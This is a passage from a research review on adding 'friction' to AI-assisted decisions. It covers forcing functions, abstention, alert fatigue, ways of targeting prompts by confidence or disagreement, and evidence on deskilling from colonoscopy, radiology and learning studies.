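This experiment shows that questions can help people use good information. Because the AI was always right, the experiment couldn't test whether questions also protect people from bad information, which is the main concern with over-reliance. A question from a faulty system could direct attention to the wrong point, and people may notice that less easily than a wrong answer because a question contains no claim.

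*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma et al., 2025) extends a single question into a discussion between a person and an AI about predicting graduate admissions decisions. Each gives an estimate of how individual factors, such as an applicant's grades, affect the chance of admission. They then discuss the factors on which they disagree, and both can revise their estimates. A specialised model provides the AI's predictions, and a large language model handles the conversation.

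In an exploratory evaluation, participants relied on this system more appropriately and performed better than those given a conventional explanation. However, the system asks people to commit to a view, divides the problem into factors and adds a conversation, so it is hard to know which of these changes helped. Letting the AI revise its view also creates a new risk, because it may drop a useful objection too readily when a person is confident but wrong.

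Sarkar, as described by Fregosi and colleagues, goes further and suggests that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" instead of an assistant. It would raise counter-arguments, unusual cases or other ways of looking at a problem, so that people have to defend or change their position. Drosos and colleagues (2025) studied a modest form of this in *"It makes you think"*, giving 24 people tasks in which an AI helped them draw up a shortlist. Some also saw provocations, short texts that criticised the AI's suggestions and offered alternatives.

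The provocations led some participants to think critically about the suggestions and about their own approach. People's reactions depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew, how responsible they felt and whether they could act on the criticism. The study did not measure whether the shortlists improved. If an AI criticises every suggestion, good or bad, people may learn to ignore the criticism, as they ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

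### When the system gives no answer

The simplest way to prevent people from copying a doubtful answer is to withhold it. *Frictional AI* (Natali, 2024) includes this approach among "cautious protocols", in which a system gives several possible answers or none.

One method, conformal prediction, gives a set of answers that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A doctor might see three possible diagnoses and have to choose between them. The method is less useful for yes-or-no questions, because a set that contains both "fracture" and "no fracture" rules out neither and amounts to abstention.

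Whether abstention reduces errors depends on how well people do alone in the cases the system leaves to them. In the earlier confidence-score example, the software marked 10% of X-rays as uncertain and was wrong on 15.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The table compares checking the uncertain answers, as in that example, with receiving no answer for those X-rays.

| What happens with the uncertain 10% | Errors, as a share of all X-rays |
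|---|---|
| She accepts the software's answers without checking | 2.0% |
| She checks the software's answers | 0.76% |
| The software abstains, and she is right 80% of the time | 2.45% |
| The software abstains, and she is right 90% of the time | 1.45% |
| The software abstains, and she is right 97% of the time | 0.75% |

Having the AI abstain on the difficult X-rays is better than having her accept its answers unchecked only if she is right on more than 84.5% of them. To match the results of checking its answers, she would have to be right on about 97%, because abstention makes her look at the image but gives her no second opinion.

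Abstention compares more favourably if seeing a verdict makes her worse at checking. If seeing the software's answer halves her chance of catching an error, from 80% to 40%, the total error rate with checking rises from 0.76% to 1.38%. Abstention would then match it if she were right about 91% of the time alone. A hospital could measure both figures before deciding whether its software should withhold doubtful answers. It would also have to monitor the other 90% of X-rays, since people may trust the answers they receive more if they know it withholds the doubtful ones.

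### Approval and accuracy

Many claims for these designs rest partly on users' opinions of them. In the three spine studies, those opinions were a poor guide to whether a design helped the users.

| Design | Effect on accuracy | Users' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | No clear effect overall; gains mainly among specialists | 62% of usefulness ratings in the upper half of the scale; residents gave higher ratings than specialists |
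| The AI's past errors | A slight fall, not statistically significant | More experienced doctors gave higher ratings |
| Judicial protocol | Not inferior to unaided reading; some gain among experienced clinicians | 57% of ratings positive; no clear difference by experience |

When shown similar cases, none of the residents improved, yet they found the support more useful than specialists did. When shown the AI's past errors, experienced doctors valued the examples more than less experienced doctors did, but made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes. These doctors may have valued the chance to examine the AI's judgment even when it didn't improve their own. But a hospital that chose a system based on these ratings could easily choose one that made no difference or did slight harm.

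Fregosi describes the 57% for the judicial protocol as a share of participants and reports that it was significantly above one half. But 57% of the 16 participants is about nine people, which would not be significantly more than half. The figure probably refers to 288 ratings, one for each X-ray that each person read. Several ratings from one doctor are weaker evidence of general approval than the same number from different doctors.

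Preliminary findings from Rubegni, Natali and colleagues (2025) suggest that radiologists may welcome evaluative AI. Eleven radiologists in Switzerland used two prototypes to read MRI scans. One prototype suggested a single diagnosis, and the other offered three or four with evidence and example images. The radiologists thought the second prototype would fit their work better, with a median score of 5.0 against 3.4. This was the only difference that remained significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Both prototypes scored 4.2 for ease of use, so the extra options did not seem to deter the radiologists. However, the main outcomes were the radiologists' opinions, and two researchers ran the sessions by video call, which may have encouraged polite answers.

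These results differ from those of Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants handled the AI's mistakes best with the systems they liked least. Those systems made people wait for the AI's advice or answer before seeing it, while evidence and examples give people something to use in return for their effort. Two clinicians who helped design the similar-case system also pointed out that doctors are used to learning from published cases.

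Some advocates of judicial protocols care less about approval or accuracy than about agency, the sense that a decision is one's own. This is closer to Frischmann and Selinger's argument for friction, which doesn't depend on error rates. Fregosi and colleagues have written a 22-item questionnaire to measure agency, covering how much people felt the system influenced them, how much the decision felt like theirs and how responsible they felt for it. One item is about whether people would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system. Agreement counts as a sign of agency, but a doctor could also agree because the system gave her no useful information, and she would have to disagree if it had corrected her mistake.

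## What friction costs and which decisions to slow down

Designs that leave more of a decision to the doctor usually take more of her time, which is limited. If this friction prevents more errors on some X-rays than on others, the hospital will do better to use it mainly on those than to slow every decision equally. To do that, the hospital needs to know how much time friction takes and how to identify the decisions where it is likely to help.

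### What ophthalmologists feared losing

At Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, eye doctors screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Since 2018, software has labelled each image green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues interviewed seven of the doctors and watched three at work. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. With ten images per patient, that saves about 100 seconds.

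The software detects only two signs of diabetic eye disease, so a doctor who spends a third of the usual time on images it labels green is more likely to miss other problems. One doctor described a large tumour on an image that the software had labelled green.

The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype with three forms of friction.

| Step | When it applies | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
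| Hear the story first: the doctor enters a diagnosis before seeing the software's findings | Every patient | She loses the quick overview and has to study every image |
| Decision justification: the doctor writes down her reasons | When she finds something abnormal | Extra writing that repeats the patient's record |
| Consider the opposite: the software shows what it found | When she finds nothing but the software does | It can feel like being corrected |

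The doctors worried mainly about losing time. Three of the six believed that the steps would make them more accurate but slower, while the other three doubted that their diagnoses could get any more accurate. "Efficiency is king today," one said. Four did not mind losing the coloured labels, mostly because they ignored them or looked at them last. The same step can therefore slow some doctors much more than others. All six thought the steps could help inexperienced screeners, so a hospital might choose which people to slow down as well as which cases.

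These were opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy. The real delay may be smaller than doctors fear. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's. However, they agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful. The Aalborg doctors who use the labels might lose more time, because green labels let them check healthy eyes quickly.

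Friction can also make people like or trust a system less. Participants in the 2021 meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex than the standard ones. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI made participants engage more but trust it less. Showing the AI's confidence improved their performance without requiring them to answer questions, though some were unsure whether to believe the figure.

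Sometimes the extra effort brings no benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Adding steps to a chatbot

Too little friction could leave people inattentive and too much could wear them out, so a moderate amount might seem safest. *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI* (Malaguti, Karran and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain chatbot with two versions that added friction. *Interaction Friction in AI* (Malaguti, 2024), a master's thesis, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

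Thirty-four people from a Canadian business school did office tasks, such as ordering a laptop or claiming an expense. Everyone did some tasks without AI and others with one of three chatbots. The first was plain, the second displayed a summary of the person's request, and the third sent people to a form they could fill in alongside the chat.

| Average | No AI | Plain chatbot | With summary | With form |
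|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.47 | 5.88 | 5.34 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 6.10 | 6.02 | 5.62 |
| Sense of control (1 to 100) | 77.7 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 70.6 |
| Time per task | 124 seconds | 159 seconds | 131 seconds | 148 seconds |

People rated the summary version significantly higher than the form version for usefulness and sense of control. But neither version differed significantly from the plain chatbot on any measure, so the results do not show that moderate friction works better than none. The thesis's abstract nevertheless concludes that "controlled friction" improves people's perceptions and their decision-making. With about 11 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

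The summary also hardly counts as friction, because it gives people information without requiring them to do anything. Malaguti measured performance only by the time taken, so the experiment could not show whether either addition helped people catch a mistake.

A tool that seems effortless can still be slow. People took about a third longer with the plain chatbot than without AI, although this comparison is rough because all the tasks without AI were payslip requests, which may be faster than ordering a laptop.

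### A prompt on every case

Friction may also stop working because of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears without consequence. Doctors who see many computer alerts can come to dismiss them automatically, which is called alert fatigue. If diagnostic software is wrong on 2% of X-rays, a prompt on every X-ray interrupts 49 correct answers for each wrong one, so a radiologist soon learns that stopping to check rarely changes anything.

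Möhle and Thiesse (2026), in *The Friction-Performance Paradox*, list habituation as one of the limits of friction. They distinguish procedural friction, such as extra clicks, from epistemic friction, such as cues that an answer is open to challenge or needs checking. Clicks can become automatic, and cues can also lose their meaning, since a warning on every X-ray doesn't help people decide which one to check. Their theory still needs a full test, as they have run only a pilot with 38 people.

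Short experiments can easily miss habituation. Participants in the meal experiment answered 12 scored questions in each condition, whereas a radiologist might see the same prompt thousands of times a year.

In the earlier checking example, the software is wrong on 20 of every 1,000 X-rays and marks 100 of the 1,000 as uncertain. Those 100 contain 15.5 of the 20 errors on average. A check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors.

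| Where the prompt appears | Checking time per 1,000 X-rays | Errors caught, of 20 | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every X-ray | 1,000 minutes | 16 | 62.5 minutes |
| A random tenth | 100 minutes | 1.6 | 62.5 minutes |
| The tenth marked uncertain | 100 minutes | 12.4 | 8.1 minutes |

The first row assumes that the radiologist checks the thousandth X-ray as carefully as the first. If she got so used to the prompts that her catch rate fell from 80% to below 62%, she would catch fewer errors with prompts on every X-ray than with prompts on only the uncertain tenth.

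Bach and colleagues recommend using friction periodically, partly so that doctors feel less constantly fact-checked. One of their ophthalmologists liked the idea of occasionally having to think for himself. Judging by the table, random prompts are a poor way to catch errors directly. They could still be worthwhile if they kept doctors more alert between prompts, and some would appear on X-rays where the software is confidently wrong.

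### Slowing down by stakes or by the AI's uncertainty

A hospital could reserve friction for decisions where an error would do the most harm. Under the checking model, if software is wrong on 2% of X-rays, a one-minute check is worthwhile only when an error would do harm equivalent to more than 62.5 minutes of lost time. Suppose that one X-ray in ten shows a spine, and that an error on a spine X-ray does harm equivalent to 600 minutes of lost time, compared with 30 minutes for the others. The hospital should then prompt a check on every spine X-ray but not on the others.

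Even some strong supporters of friction accept part of this reasoning. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that effortless AI discourages people from thinking, but they agree that effortless design suits low-stakes searches for information. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether a rule based on stakes reduces errors.

Such a rule can fail because nobody knows the stakes until someone has read the X-ray. A routine wrist X-ray might show a tumour. Staff who fear blame might also classify nearly everything as high-stakes, which would bring back the prompt on almost every case. Small harms can also add up. In the example, the software's errors would cause 540 minutes of harm across the 900 ordinary X-rays and 1,200 minutes across the 100 spine X-rays, so nearly a third of the harm would come from X-rays that never trigger a prompt.

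Using the AI's uncertainty to choose what to check avoids having to judge the stakes in advance. The software gives a confidence score, and a score below a chosen level triggers a check. In the example, checking a tenth of the X-rays this way catches 12.4 of the 20 errors. Some real data support this approach, since most of the mistakes Bansal and colleagues' AI made on reviews were among its less confident answers.

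The rule fails when the AI is confidently wrong. In the example, the 900 confident answers include 4.5 errors, and none of them triggers a prompt. The radiologist may also be reassured when no prompt appears and look less carefully, as the Aalborg doctors did with green images. If the hospital buys a different X-ray machine, the software might make many more mistakes without becoming any less confident, so prompts would appear no more often than before.

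A confidence score also covers only the question the software answers. Software that looks for fractures can correctly give a high score for "no fracture" and still leave a tumour unmarked. A hospital that wants doctors to find other diseases therefore needs some checks that do not depend on the score.

### Slowing down when the person and the AI disagree

Disagreement between the doctor and the software is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. The "consider the opposite" step in the Aalborg prototype challenges the doctor only when she finds nothing and the software finds something. Four of the six ophthalmologists thought it would be the most helpful step for avoiding missed details.

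In the earlier worked example, the radiologist and the software disagree on 34 of 100 X-rays. These include 12 of the software's 20 mistakes and 22 of the radiologist's 30. Both make their other eight mistakes on the same X-rays, where nothing prompts her to look again.

The rule also saves the hospital time only on the second look, because the radiologist has to read every X-ray before anyone knows whether she disagrees with the software. And she may dismiss the challenge if she has a low opinion of the software. One Aalborg ophthalmologist compared the prototype to a janitor lecturing an executive, though he said he would accept correction from a very skilled system.

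Disagreement between several AI systems could trigger a check without the person having to make their own reading first. Xu and colleagues propose showing people the conflicting arguments and having one system act as a devil's advocate. They warn that similar language models tend to agree too readily, so the models would have to differ enough to make different mistakes. It is also hard to tell whether such conflict makes people think, because eye movements between the competing arguments might reflect confusion as easily as careful comparison.

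### Slowing down people who trust the AI most

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a rule for adding delays based on how much people said they trusted an AI, from 0 to 10. When trust was above 8, the system showed its recommendation but made people wait 10 seconds before deciding. When trust was below 5, the system showed a message for 10 seconds that the AI was thinking, and then showed its recommendation.

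The pause at high trust reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate, but the message at low trust did not reduce under-reliance. This may be because the pause gave people time to examine a recommendation, while the message gave them nothing new to consider. In the same paper, switching between explanations for and against the recommendation according to people's trust also improved reliance and accuracy. How a system uses an interruption may therefore matter as much as when it interrupts.

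Stated trust has several weaknesses as a signal:

- People may rely on a system more or less than their ratings suggest.
- Someone who trusts an excellent system highly has good reason to, and will mostly have to wait before making correct decisions.
- Asking for a rating takes time in itself.
- A person who works out that a rating of 9 brings a delay can answer 8.

People's confidence in their own answers can also help identify which decisions to slow down. A hospital might ask a radiologist to take a second look when she is unsure of her reading but about to accept the software's. This would miss the mistakes she makes confidently. Asking her to rate her confidence could also change how she behaves, since *Engaging with AI* notes earlier findings that reflecting on one's own confidence can add mental effort and make people more sceptical.

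*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) treats confidence as something to change. If a radiologist tends to defer on X-rays that she reads better than the software, a system could try to raise her confidence on those X-rays and lower it where she overrules good advice. But the system would first have to predict whether she or the software is more likely to be right, and if that prediction is wrong, it will push her confidence in the wrong direction.

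### Learning when to interrupt

Each of the rules so far uses one signal, and a person has to choose the cut-off. Buçinca and other researchers proposed learning a rule from past behaviour in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the best results over time. It is "offline" when the program learns from existing records instead of experimenting on people as they work.

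To build such a system, a hospital would

1. record the case, the doctor, the kind of support she received and what happened,
2. choose what to improve, such as accuracy,
3. have the program estimate which support worked best in each situation, and
4. use those estimates to choose the support for new decisions.

In a hypothetical example, the records might show that beginners catch more errors when they answer before seeing the advice, while experts do best when they see the advice and a confidence score immediately. The program could then delay the advice only for beginners, and perhaps only on difficult X-rays.

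The researchers trained separate policies for improving accuracy and for helping people learn the task, and they present the approach as promising. The two aims could call for different support, since showing a correct answer may prevent an error now but withholding it may teach the person more.

A learned policy is limited by the records it was trained on. Those records can't show the value of a step that nobody has tried, and the policy may recommend the wrong support after an update changes the software's mistakes. If the records cover only a few weeks, the policy may choose prompts that work at first but that people later ignore. Training also requires data on which decisions were right, which a hospital may not have for months.

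### The case for seamless tools

Friction takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. In 2018, Denmark's 383 ophthalmologists were responsible for close to 700,000 patients, or about 1,800 each. If each screening takes longer, some patients wait longer, and their disease can progress in the meantime. A fair evaluation has to weigh that harm against the errors that friction prevents.

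Some reliance that looks like a bias may also be reasonable. Collins's *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* discusses an experiment in which participants made estimates about students with an AI's help. The experimenters told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice examples that matched that figure. On the test examples, its accuracy was only 66.5%. People who gave its advice a lot of weight were acting sensibly on false information. Telling them the true figure would have been a more obvious remedy than slowing them down.

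Designers can also make checking easier, as the drawn paths did in the maze experiments, instead of making acceptance harder. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify and steer the AI's work.

The most serious objection to friction is that human checking can add errors. Let q be the share of the software's answers that are wrong, d the share of those that a person corrects, and r the share of right answers that she wrongly overrules. Checking reduces errors only if

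q × d > (1 − q) × r

If software is wrong on 2% of X-rays and a radiologist corrects 80% of its errors, her review lowers the error rate only if r, the share of right answers she wrongly overrules, is below about 1.6%. If she overrules one right answer in 50, the final error rate is 2.36%, higher than the 2% the hospital would get by accepting every answer unchecked. If the software is wrong on only 0.1% of X-rays, her review helps only if she overrules fewer than one right answer in 1,000.

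People can also overrule good advice. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters rejected about 15% of a flawless AI's recommendations. Friction could make this worse by encouraging people to resist advice in general. For a narrow task that software does very well, full automation may therefore prevent more errors than human checking.

Improving the software can also prevent more errors than improving the checking. Unchecked software with a 0.5% error rate would leave fewer errors than the software with a 2% error rate does after its uncertain answers are checked (0.76%), and would save the radiologist's time.

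However, these calculations count only errors on the question the software answers. A doctor who looks at an eye can notice a tumour that software for diabetic eye disease was never meant to find, and full automation would remove that chance. The calculations also assume that the software's error rate stays the same. If the software deteriorated like the AI in the heart-sound experiment, full automation would pass on every mistake. Human review would be only a partial safeguard, since few participants in that experiment mentioned the decline unprompted.

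A hospital can estimate d and r for its own staff by adding X-rays with known diagnoses to the normal workload. If the radiologists overrule too many correct answers on ordinary wrist X-rays but catch most of the errors on spine X-rays, the hospital could remove the prompt for wrists and keep it for spines. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the radiologists still respond to the prompt.

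## What happens to skill after months of assisted work

If the hospital also tested its radiologists with the software switched off, it might find that they missed more fractures than they had a year earlier. This could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| What has happened | Example | How a test would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | A radiologist used to find hairline fractures but no longer can, because the software has been finding them for her | She does worse without the software than she did before it arrived, even when she tries hard |
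| Skill never acquired | A trainee has always had the software and never learned to find them | He does worse without the software than trainees who learned without it |
| Skill not used | A radiologist can still find them but looks less carefully while the software is on | She misses fractures that the software misses, but does as well as ever when it is off |

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which Bainbridge predicted for plant operators in 1983. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the failure to acquire a skill "upskilling inhibition". Most experiments on over-reliance measure only whether people use their skill while they have help, and most friction is meant to increase that use.

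Habit can make it hard to tell from an unaided test whether someone has lost a skill. After months of waiting for software to mark fractures, a radiologist may search less thoroughly even when the software is off. Her score would then fall, even though she could still search properly if someone reminded her.

### How much of the medical literature measures skill

Natali and colleagues searched three databases for papers on AI and deskilling in medicine, followed up citations, and reviewed 22 papers in detail. Six were interview studies of people's attitudes and opinions, ten were conceptual reviews, four were other reviews or essays, and two were opinion pieces. None of these kinds of paper tests clinicians' skills before and after AI is introduced.

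The 22 papers covered 17 concerns, including weaker physical examination and poorer communication with patients. The most common, in eight papers each, were loss of clinical knowledge and poorer clinical reasoning. These counts show how many papers discussed a problem and are weak evidence of how often it happens. The search terms also included "deskilling" and "skills erosion", so the search could easily have missed studies that found no loss of skill.

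Some papers explain how assisted work might erode skill. If AI handles all the simple slides, future pathologists may never become familiar with the most common lesions. One interviewee argued that expertise depends on the number and difficulty of the cases a clinician handles, so the lighter workload AI promises would also mean less practice.

The review also cites an experiment by Tsai and colleagues (2003), in which junior doctors read electrocardiograms less accurately when a computer had annotated them wrongly. This is evidence that the doctors relied too much on the aid while they had it, but it does not show how well they could read electrocardiograms without one. Natali and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers confuse losing skills with failing to acquire them, and lack clear ways to measure either.

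### The Polish colonoscopy study

Days after the journal accepted that review, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a direct measurement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

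In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from a period of about three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, averaging 28 years' experience.

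| Period and type | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unassisted | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unassisted | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, assisted | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

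In both periods, the doctors found about six advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies. They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones are rare enough that a real change could have escaped detection in the study.

### Other explanations for the fall

Other things besides AI changed between the two periods the study compared. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also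 have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could not fully check this because they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

Chance could explain part of the fall too. A centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a lower one in the next, and the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell furthest, by 12.1 points. The fall was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

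The assisted colonoscopies are a further reason for caution. In a pooled analysis of 20 trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points, so doctors who had kept their skill should have reached about 36% with it. The doctors in the study reached only 25.3%, below their unassisted rate before the AI arrived, though not by a statistically clear margin. Busier days, healthier patients or a general decline in how carefully doctors searched would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because it makes the doctors in the comparison group worse.

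Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose it in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at the task the AI does well and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, as if waiting for it to mark something.

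Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the researchers did not have it. In their reply to the letters, they described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this did not require laboratory results.

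| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

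This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. The statistical intervals are wide enough to allow a fall of roughly five points in either group, close to the fall in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase. The study also had no group that never used AI, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some deskilling. The more experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case it was unlikely to change how they worked.

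The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors missed mainly small polyps, the same change in Norway might not have shown up.

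Evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start is thinner. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies. But they used existing records on only six doctors, so one or two talented people in the AI group could have produced the difference.

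### Desirable difficulty

Learning research suggests that friction could protect skill. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve later memory. Examples include spacing out practice and testing yourself instead of rereading.

A test given soon after studying can favor a method that leads to worse recall later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more (81% vs. 75%). A week later, those who had tested themselves recalled more (56% vs. 42%).

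By the same reasoning, a radiologist who works out a diagnosis herself may do no better today but be more skilled next year. But difficulty alone is not enough to improve learning. In Taylor and colleagues' four experiments with 882 people, the hard-to-read typeface Sans Forgetica did not improve memory and sometimes made it worse.

Recalling a passage gives students practice at the task they will face later, which deciphering letters does not. This suggests sorting forms of friction by whether they give people practice at the skill they need. Making a radiologist wait 30 seconds or click through a warning gives her no practice at reading X-rays unless she uses the time to study the image. Requiring her to make her own diagnosis does give her practice, but she may not learn from it if nobody tells her when she is wrong, because she may keep repeating the same mistake.

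### An explanation without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what people learn from different kinds of AI help. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a certain nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions with different meals. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned, again without help.

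The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different form of AI help and some questions without AI. After some of these unassisted questions, participants learned only whether they had been right, and after others they also read the explanation.

The table gives gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% right to 75% right would score 0.5.

| AI help | People | Gain while AI was helping | Gain later, after AI help | Gain later, after right-or-wrong feedback | Gain later, after feedback and explanation |
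|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation together | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Every form of AI help improved people's choices at the time. But people who saw the AI's answer learned no more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback. Earlier work had found that such feedback teaches about as little as no feedback. People who saw only the explanation learned clearly more. They had to connect the fact about avocados to the meals shown, and this small step seems to have been enough for them to learn. The result held in a second sample of unpaid volunteers, whose size the paper gives as both 270 and 300.

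It is more surprising that answering first did not help people learn, because it is a cognitive forcing function and makes people attempt the task. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may lead people to reflect on what they already know without taking in the AI's explanation. However, people who answered first and then received feedback with the same explanation did learn. They knew for certain whether they had been right, whereas people in the AI condition had only the output of a system they had been told was sometimes wrong. People might therefore learn more from human-first protocols if they later found out the correct diagnosis.

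The AI was always right, so the experiments did not test what people would learn from a faulty explanation. They also never compared an explanation alone with an answer and explanation in the same group of people. The session took about six minutes, which is too short to show whether anyone remembered the facts a week later. People with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than those with a low need (0.39 against 0.26), so giving explanations alone could widen the gap between them.

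Two later experiments, described above, also suggest that the form of the help affects how well people do without it. Contrastive explanations improved people's independent decisions, and misleading explanations left people with flawed strategies.

### Unaided work after using a language model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, which followed nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students over several lessons. The students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. They then sat an exam without AI.

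| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Withholding the answer apparently prevented the harm, but even far better practice scores did not lead to better exam scores. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor also had the correct solutions and common mistakes in its instructions, so it made fewer errors, which may account for some of the difference.

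*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by two Anthropic researchers, found a similar loss among adults. In the study, 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not, and were not clearly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway.

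In both experiments, people were learning something new. The results are evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not that an experienced radiologist or programmer would lose one.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work, which measured effort rather than skill. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. These are self-reports from a single survey, and people may not judge their own effort accurately. Putting less thought into a task may also be reasonable when the task is routine, such as a simple email.

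For the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated, and most of them had trouble quoting from an essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had worked alone used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity, but this result is very uncertain because each group had only nine people. Weaker connectivity also doesn't mean that someone has lost the ability to write.

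### Practising without the AI

None of these studies compared people who used AI with and without friction for months and then tested both groups unaided. Such a trial would show directly whether friction preserves skill. The existing evidence somewhat supports designs that make people work out the answer, but it comes mainly from novices and short sessions.

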